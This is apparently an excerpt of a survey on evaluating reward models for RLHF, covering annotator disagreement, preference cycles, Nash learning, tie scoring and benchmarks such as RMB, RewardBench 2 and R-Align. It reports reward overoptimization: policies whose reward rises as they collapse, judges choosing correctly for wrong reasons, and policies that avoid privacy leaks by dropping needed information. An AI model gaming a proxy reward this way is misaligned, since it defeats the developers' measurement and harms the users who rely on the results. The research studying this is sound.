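Most preference datasets publish one label per pair, which hides any disagreement among annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets. MultiPref had four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 had three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this standard, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

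The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. The most common reason was length, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, one annotator might prefer a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or silver necklace, and another a 356-word answer. Other disagreements came from formatting, from prompts with two sensible interpretations, and from whether or how to refuse a request. Errors in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24%, respectively. These percentages come from small samples, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs. Still, taste and unclear prompts seem to matter much more than carelessness.

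Disagreement of this kind and labeling mistakes both lower the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, but more careful labeling reduces only the mistakes. Some researchers still treat the two alike. Oprea and Bâra (2026), for example, describe annotators' different tastes in detail in *Preference learning in shades of gray* but classify them as noise in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score two answers nearly as far apart when people disagree as when they agree. They combined each pair's annotations into one label and trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better answer, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave the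 answer it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred when MultiPref annotators agreed, and 76% when most of them called the pair a tie.

If a reward model scores disputed pairs as decisively as agreed ones, a policy trained on those scores learns one group's taste as firmly as it learns that a correct answer beats a wrong one. Developers who measure only accuracy have no reason to fix this, because when annotators split evenly, a reward model matches half of their votes whichever answer it prefers and however far apart it scores the two. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores, and these were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

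### A cycle of preferences

Just as one person can produce a cycle by switching between consistent rankings, a group can produce one when its members hold different rankings. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. A reward model has to put the three answers in some order. The order A, B, C agrees with 60% of votes on the first two pairs but only 40% on the third, so its accuracy is

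(60% + 60% + 40%) / 3 = 53.3%

No other order does better. A model that looks at both answers together can predict the majority's choice on every pair and reach 60%.

Such models existed before, but they had to process every pair of answers, which means 120 pairs for 16 answers. Their judgments could also change with the order in which the two answers appeared. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model. It processes each answer once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, answer i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and

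log odds of i over j = aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ

If every b is 1, the formula reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the points (a, b) for A, B and C are spaced evenly around a circle, each answer beats the next by the same margin, and a radius of 0.68 gives the 60% cycle. With enough numbers per answer, the formula can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four sets of cyclic preferences, which they built from UltraFeedback using cycles among qualities such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model got 100% on all four sets, and Bradley-Terry reward models got between 50.0% and 62.9%. A fixed order can correctly rank at most two of the three pairs in a perfectly consistent cycle, or 66.7%, so the result confirms the mathematics. Because the researchers built the cycles themselves, the result doesn't show that real preferences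 contain them.

The general preference model also scored higher on RewardBench, by 82.3 to 74.9 with a 2-billion-parameter base model and 91.9 to 90.6 with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures are for whichever number of dimensions scored best on the benchmark. RewardBench compares two answers per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three, so the gain probably comes from something other than the ability to represent cycles, such as a more flexible output layer.

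Results for trained policies were less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with the two kinds of model at two model sizes, with two training methods and after each of three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges a policy's answers against reference answers, the policies trained with the general preference model had a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons. But they also wrote longer answers every time, and after the benchmark's correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

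### Nash learning from human feedback

If preferences form a cycle, no single answer is best, and it isn't obvious what a policy should learn. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed looking for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time:

best policy = the π that maximizes its lowest win rate against any rival π′

In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium. In the 60% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 60% of the time to one that always answers C. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time, which wins half the time against any rival. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects a divided population better than a policy that always gives one answer. Their preference model also directly predicts which answer in a pair is preferred, so in principle its prediction for A and B doesn't depend on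 whether C was in the data.

Nash learning can favor a different policy from RLHF even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and a developer must choose between two policies. The first always writes an answer with a score of 1. The second writes an answer scoring 10 a quarter of the time and an answer scoring 0 the rest of the time. The second has the higher average score, 2.5, but people would prefer its answer only about 45% of the time. RLHF would therefore choose the second policy, and Nash learning would choose the first. Which policy is better depends on whether the size of the scores has any meaning beyond predicting choices.

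In training, the current policy writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that the first answer wins, minus one half. Munos and colleagues tried 12 variants on Reddit summaries, with PaLM 2 Large as judge. The best, whose opponent was a blend of the current policy and the starting policy, beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Seven of the 12 lost to the RLHF policy, and a policy trained only against the starting policy won only 14.8% of the time. The researchers say they weren't trying to show that their method is superior, since the two approaches used different learned models and a fair comparison would need larger experiments.

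Later work has focused on making training more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in simple self-play, where a policy competes against itself, and added a stabilizing step. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that fits a single ranking and a part that forms cycles.

All this matters less if cycles are rare. Munos and colleagues call the existence of intransitive human preferences a long-standing research question, and psychologists still dispute Tversky's evidence for them. Neither the Nash learning experiments nor the general preference model experiments measured how often real users' preferences form cycles. Ordinary preference datasets can't be used to measure this because they usually contain only one pair per prompt. If 5% of triples formed cycles as strong as the 60% one and the rest fitted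 a single ranking, modeling the cycles would raise accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point. Differences in taste look like the bigger problem, and there is direct evidence for them.

### The case for getting only the order right

Sun and colleagues defend single scores on different grounds. They argue that a reward model is used to identify good answers, so it needs to rank answers correctly but doesn't need to predict how often people will choose each one. It can therefore learn any transformation of the true reward that keeps the order, a property they call order consistency. The Bradley-Terry model has this property, but so do other methods, including an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether an answer was chosen or rejected. Sun and colleagues compared these approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and concluded that classifiers are an effective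 and more flexible alternative.

Pairwise accuracy measures the right thing when only the order of scores matters, as in best-of-N. But policy gradient methods also depend on the gaps between scores.

The argument also assumes that a right order exists. Sun and colleagues make this explicit by stating that each answer has one true value, from which annotators differ by personal biases. The result is the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between an annotator's biases toward two answers follows a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's model if it follows a normal distribution. This allows for disagreement, but only if the difference follows the same distribution for every pair. Income, however, affects the Pell Grant answer very differently from most others.

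Switching to a classifier doesn't avoid the problem either. If an answer's rivals are chosen at random, the probability that people choose it is its average win rate, which is the Borda count. The classifier would therefore rank the college chatbot's answers the same way the Bradley-Terry loss does.

### Scoring ties

A reward model sometimes gives both answers the same score. The standard accuracy formula counts such a tie as wrong. Researchers can also drop tied pairs or give half credit, which is the average score for a random guess. For the 60% cycle, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C equal scores, so its accuracy is 0% if ties are wrong, 50% with half credit, and undefined if ties are dropped.

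Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, show how much the choice can matter. Their benchmark tests reward models for generated video on 8,000 pairs, most of them made by damaging one property of a video, for instance by shuffling its segments. They report accuracy both with ties counted as wrong and with ties dropped, and the half-credit figures below follow from those results:

| Reward model | Pairs tied | Ties wrong | Ties dropped | Half credit |
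|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Under 1% | 73.3% | 73.6% | About 73% |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% | 69.7% | About 70% |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% | 70.3% | About 70% |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 71.3% | About 69% |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 50.7% | About 50% |

VisionReward ranks seventh of the nine reward models tested when ties count as errors and second when they are dropped. The same change moves PickScore from second to fifth, although its score stays the same. LiFT scores far below chance under one rule for ties and close to chance under the others.

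How often a model ties depends heavily on how finely it scores. PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 different scores, while LiFT produced ten and gave the same one to 40% of the videos. Li and colleagues also used general-purpose models as judges, asking for a digit from 0 to 9. When they used the digit itself as the score, one judge tied on about half of a sample of pairs. They got finer scores by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

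Li and colleagues count ties as wrong because people can see the differences in these videos. In their check, human raters agreed with the intended label on 96.4% of pairs. Counting ties as wrong is reasonable for a test of perception, but it gives a model that can't tell two videos apart the same score as one that confidently prefers the damaged video. Dropping ties lets a model raise its accuracy by scoring hard pairs as ties. Giving ties half credit fits best-of-N, where a developer would break a tie at random. None of these rules suits a pair that people consider equal, because a tie is then the right answer. RewardBench 2 has a separate set of prompts for that case.

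### Preferences stated in the prompt

*RMGAP* deals with hidden context by making the preference clear in the prompt, then testing whether reward models can follow it. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail, and then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. In a task about defining armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the best answer is short and very formal. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, and the best answer is long and casual.

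Of 24 reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork had the highest pairwise accuracy, 70.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 49.2% of the time, close to the highest result of 49.3%. If its mistakes were independent, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would pick the best answer only 34% of the time, so the mistakes must be concentrated on certain prompts. It ranked the answers identically across three wordings of the same request only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, was about as accurate when asked to rank all four answers at once, but it gave the same ranking across wordings only 16% of the time.

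The models evidently give too little weight to what the user asked for. Single scores don't explain these failures, because a reward model can score the same answer differently for different prompts. *RMGAP* puts the preference in the prompt, so each pair again has one right answer, and the benchmark can't show what a reward model should do when users disagree and the prompt doesn't say who is asking. The prompts and answers are also synthetic, and nobody has yet tested whether a higher score on the benchmark leads to a better policy.

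## Proposed replacements and the present use of accuracy, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 onward, researchers who tried to improve on pairwise accuracy mostly still compared better answers with worse ones, but changed which answers they compared and how many at a time. A few measured overoptimization directly or checked the reasons a judge gave for its choice. Some of the new tests predict best-of-N results well, but there is much less evidence that they predict reinforcement learning results. None of the main studies trained policies on more than 17 reward models.

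### Picking the best of several answers

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, thought a reward model should have to find a good answer among several, since that is how developers use it in best-of-N. Their benchmark has more than 18,000 ordinary pairs and a second set of items, each with one better answer and at least two worse ones. For the second set,

best-of-N accuracy = share of items in which the better answer outscores every worse one

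The prompts are real chatbot requests covering 49 situations, from translation to questions about violent crime. Fourteen language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 graded them. Human annotators agreed with a sample of the labels 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness, so the labels are about as noisy as those in older preference data.

The second set is much harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, got 76.4% of the harmlessness pairs right but picked the best answer in only 51.8% of the longer items. The extra computation is small, because a scalar reward model (one that outputs a single number) scores each answer only once.

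To test whether RMB predicts how well reward models work in use, Zhou and colleagues had the models choose the best of five answers to prompts from other benchmarks. RMB rankings correlated positively with the quality of the chosen answers, and best-of-N accuracy was generally a better predictor than pairwise accuracy. RewardBench rankings correlated poorly with that quality. The check covered only scalar reward models, of which RMB's leaderboard has eight. It also involved no reinforcement learning, which the researchers considered too slow and unstable, so the result supports RMB only as a test for best-of-N selection.

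### Measuring overoptimization directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to measure the failure that accuracy can miss. They worked with mathematics problems, where the correctness of an answer can serve as the gold reward. A policy wrote 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, and 14 public reward models selected among them. The researchers then fitted the best-of-N formula from Gao and colleagues, d(α − βd), once for the gold reward and once for each proxy. They defined the degree of overoptimization as

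γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold reward's curve

If the curves are identical, γ is 0. If both curves have α = 1 but β is 0.1 for the gold reward and 0.2 for the proxy, γ is about 0.19 over the tested range.

Reward models with a lower γ led to better results, with an r² above 0.7 for PPO (a correlation stronger than about 0.84). The link with best-of-N was also strong, which is less surprising because γ is calculated from best-of-N results.

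Measuring γ takes 512,000 scores per reward model, compared with about 6,000 for RewardBench's main pairs. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a cheap test that would predict it, and compared 16 designs. These six show the main pattern for one of their two policies:

| Correct answers per problem | Wrong answers per problem | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 |
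| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a randomly chosen model | One pair | 0.82 |
| 1, in three styles | 1, in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 |
| 3, from different models | 3, from different models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 |
| 3, from different models | 3, from different models | All correct must beat all wrong | 0.94 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from different models | Correct must beat all wrong | 0.94 |

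The first row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and the third shows RM-Bench's. RewardBench's human solutions average 219 tokens and skip many steps, while its machine-written solutions average 407 tokens. A reward model's bias toward long or short answers can therefore affect its score as much as its ability to judge mathematics. Using answers of similar style from many models removed most of the problem. An earlier mathematics benchmark from the same group, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), had also compared one correct solution with many wrong ones.

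The fourth row is still ordinary pairwise accuracy, averaged over nine pairs per problem. Kim and colleagues found that this kind of average predicted PPO results better than the stricter rule that every correct answer must win, although the stricter rule suited best-of-N. So in this experiment the choice of pairs mattered far more than the formula.

They also warn against designing a benchmark only to match γ. One design had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results, while another that tracked γ more closely had one of only 0.74. The warning is sensible, but the comparison covered 14 reward models, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The approach also needs a gold reward. For programming and safety, the researchers tested their preferred design on nine reward models, using best-of-16. It predicted results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench, although in safety the relationship was clear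 only in the rankings.

### RewardBench 2

Ai2's second benchmark has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished requests from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts for overlap with 20 common language model benchmarks. If the same questions appeared in both the reward model benchmark and a language model benchmark, a reward model's score could correlate with a policy's results only because the reward model had seen the questions. The benchmark is called *RewardEval* in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper.

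Every section except Ties asks for the one right answer among four, and the overall score is a plain average of the six sections. The last column gives the results of the leading model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2025, which averaged 84.1:

| Section | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot factual errors, often deep in the answer | 84.6 |
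| Precise instruction following | 160 | Notice a broken rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Tell proper refusals from harmful compliance | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Reject good answers to a slightly different question | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally correct answers alike | 81.2 |

The Ties section is the only one that uses the size of the score gaps. A typical prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 3.0 and "brown" 2.5. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but fails the second test because "red" and "green" are 2.0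 apart while "green" and "brown" are only 0.5 apart. As with the Wimbledon answers, a policy trained on those scores would learn an arbitrary preference. Developers could add this check to other benchmarks with little effort, but it works only for prompts with a known set of correct answers.

Of these tests, best-of-N has the strongest evidence. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Many of the reward models were the researchers' own variations on a few base models, so they are not independent cases. The researchers also used a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many questions right that the choice of reward model hardly mattered. RewardBench 2 is therefore likely to be less informative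 for developers with a strong policy.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

The same paper reports PPO runs with 17 reward models. Every run started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, which Ai2 had trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. That model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
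|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base model, matching data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu base model, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu base model, Skywork's data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base model | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The first nine reward models differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them ended within 1.2 points of one another. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.5. Ivison and colleagues had found the same pattern with four reward models in 2024.

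More surprisingly, the three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at best-of-N, yet they barely improved the policy with PPO. The policy trained with the most accurate one scored 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning whether the reward model and the policy come from the same base model. Here both came from Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta and Ai2 then trained them differently. Changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Training a reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt PPO results, though less.

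The evidence for the lineage effect comes from three reward models and one policy, and the paper doesn't establish what causes it. One clue is that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model. Another possible explanation, from the work on reward variance, is that a reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. Harm-aware accuracy takes the policy into account for a related reason, which a fixed benchmark score can't do.

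Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading the reward model. This takes more compute than choosing a model from a leaderboard, but less than testing candidates with PPO. Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 minutes. Training such a reward model took 64 GPU-hours for each pass through the data, and each PPO run took 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for two days).

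### Checking the judge's reasons

Generative reward models write an explanation before they choose an answer, so researchers can check whether they chose it for a good reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with almost the same accuracy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B scored 74.7% and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, and they were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. But when the researchers trained the same policy with each model, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B, even as the reward it received rose.

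The explanations were very different. Suppose someone writes that their presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because it has bullet points is right for the wrong reason, and a policy trained by that judge may learn to add bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each pair, then decide whether the judge's explanation covered the same decisive points. They defined

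fidelity score = share of pairs with both the right choice and a matching reason

On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

The fidelity score correlated at 0.947 with the average results of the trained policies, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.366. Judging from the published results, these figures cover seven judges: RRM-32B, two Qwen3 models, and four versions of those models that the researchers had trained further. Most of the gap comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations are about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, and six judges are too few to establish that difference. Two of those six had been trained to give matching reasons, so the sample favors the new measure.

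Still, the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is a good example of a failure that accuracy missed and that checking the reasons might have caught. The test is expensive because a strong language model has to read every explanation. Its results also depend on that model's opinions. When Gemini 3 Pro was both the judge under test and the checker, its share of correct choices with mismatched reasons was at most half that of any other judge on all three benchmarks. The test also doesn't work for scalar reward models, which give no reasons.

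### Personal preferences and a sample of six

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 pairs contains two competent answers, but only one meets that user's criteria, which come from an existing dataset of questions and user histories. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 72% to 76% accuracy depending on the subject.

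In the main test, the models don't see the user's history, so they can beat chance only because some personal wishes, such as wanting practical advice, are common. The score therefore partly measures how well a model guesses what most people would want.

Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to select answers and to train a small policy, and had another language model grade the results against the users' criteria. The Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and policy rank was 0.257 for best-of-16 and 0.371 for PPO. They emphasize that two older personalized test sets did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. They also report an NDCG above 0.9, but under their version of that ranking measure, any order of six models that puts the right one first scores at least 0.90.

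They defend the small sample by pointing out that each model's accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the six accuracies reliable, but it doesn't make six models enough to measure a correlation. The following intervals use the same approximation as for the nine reward models in PPE:

| Measure and use | Reward models | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
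| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Degree of overoptimization, PPO | 14 | At least 0.84 in size | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Fidelity score, reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Accuracy of the same judges | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The correlation in the second row, calculated from Malik and colleagues' results, is fairly high only because of one very poor reward model. Without that model, it falls to 0.21.

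### Accuracy as a minimum requirement

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but doesn't guarantee it. Their results with three deliberately poor reward models, trained on data with reversed preferences, fit this view. Training with one that scored 22.1, close to guessing, left the policy's performance almost unchanged. Training with another, which scored 6.1 because it usually preferred wrong answers, lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

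In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) provide a more realistic test. They trained AI agents that send messages for a user and have access to the user's email, calendar and other records. A good message includes what the recipient needs without revealing anything private. The researchers collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared two messages for each situation and explained their choices.

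Three small language models served as both policies and judges. Before training, they predicted people's preferences (first message, second message or tie) with an accuracy of only 43% to 52%. Policies trained with these judges got worse. After the researchers trained the judges on the annotations, accuracy rose to between 77% and 83%, and the policies improved. The table gives the share of messages that neither leaked private details nor left out necessary ones:

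| Model | Judge accuracy, before and after training | Starting policy | With trained judge | With untrained judge shown annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43% → 77% | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% → 77% | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 52% → 83% | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

In the last column, the researchers used the same untrained judges but showed them annotations people had written about two other messages for the same situation. This worked best for all three models. The judges' low accuracy without the annotations was therefore a poor predictor of how useful they would be with them. A developer also can't measure their accuracy with the annotations on the usual test pairs, because the annotations contain the answers.

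The trained judges had another weakness that their accuracy didn't reveal. Their training targets included leaks but not omissions, and the policies learned to avoid leaks partly by leaving out necessary information.

Personalized RewardBench contains a counterexample to a fixed minimum accuracy. InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model was the least accurate of the six, with 48.5%, 59.0% and 55.8% on the three subjects, yet the policy trained on it scored 0.329, just behind the best at 0.333. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model was 67% to 72% accurate, but its policy scored 0.142, barely above the starting score of about 0.136. The same InternLM2 model helped one policy and ruined two others in the experiments by Shang and colleagues.

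A likely explanation is that judging the benchmark pairs takes different skills from judging the policy's answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers in each pair, and they differ mainly in how well they suit the individual user. The policy had only half a billion parameters, and its answers probably varied much more in basic quality. A reward model could therefore be near chance on the benchmark and still be useful for scoring the policy's answers. PPO also ran without a KL penalty, which gave policies more freedom to exploit flaws in the more accurate reward models.

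Accuracy works as a minimum requirement when the test pairs resemble what the reward model will score and the model has the same information in the test as it will have in training. A near-chance result under those conditions is a good reason not to start an expensive training run, while a near-chance result on someone else's benchmark is a reason to investigate further.

### Scalar reward models, rubrics and judges in 2026

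Programs that check answers are now common in training for mathematics and programming, but they are hard to extend to tasks that depend on judgment. Tamber and colleagues compared their judges with an existing reward that searches a message for listed private and required details. That reward improved all three policies, but less than the judges shown human annotations did. A text search can't detect whether a paraphrase reveals a secret. Lai and colleagues still describe RLHF as indispensable for subjective tasks.

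Developers can also give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash each user's actual criteria and history, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. Those same criteria had defined the right answers, so the result shows that the judge can apply a good rubric, but not that good rubrics are easy to write. When another model inferred the criteria from the user's history, reward models often did only slightly better than with no information about the user.

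Generative judges are now serious competitors to scalar reward models, but they haven't made them obsolete. Six of the top ten models on RMB in 2024 were generative, while a scalar model still ranked first in the published results of RewardBench 2, ahead of much larger judges. Scalar models also need less computation when used in training. A scalar model rates four answers to a prompt by producing four scores, whereas Tamber and colleagues' judges compared all six pairs in both orders, which takes 12 written judgments.

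Pairwise accuracy is still used despite these changes. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports it alongside RMB's best-of-N accuracy, and Ma and colleagues made it their main measure in 2026. *PrivacyAlign* reports it for each judge before describing the policies. Even *R-Align*, which criticizes the measure, reports it for every judge on three benchmarks.

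Accuracy has also become a training target. Researchers now often train generative judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge picks the answer labelled as better and 0 when it doesn't, so the average reward is the judge's pairwise accuracy. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices made for the wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. A policy trained with the new judge averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 with the original judge and 61.7 with a judge that also had to get the reasons right.
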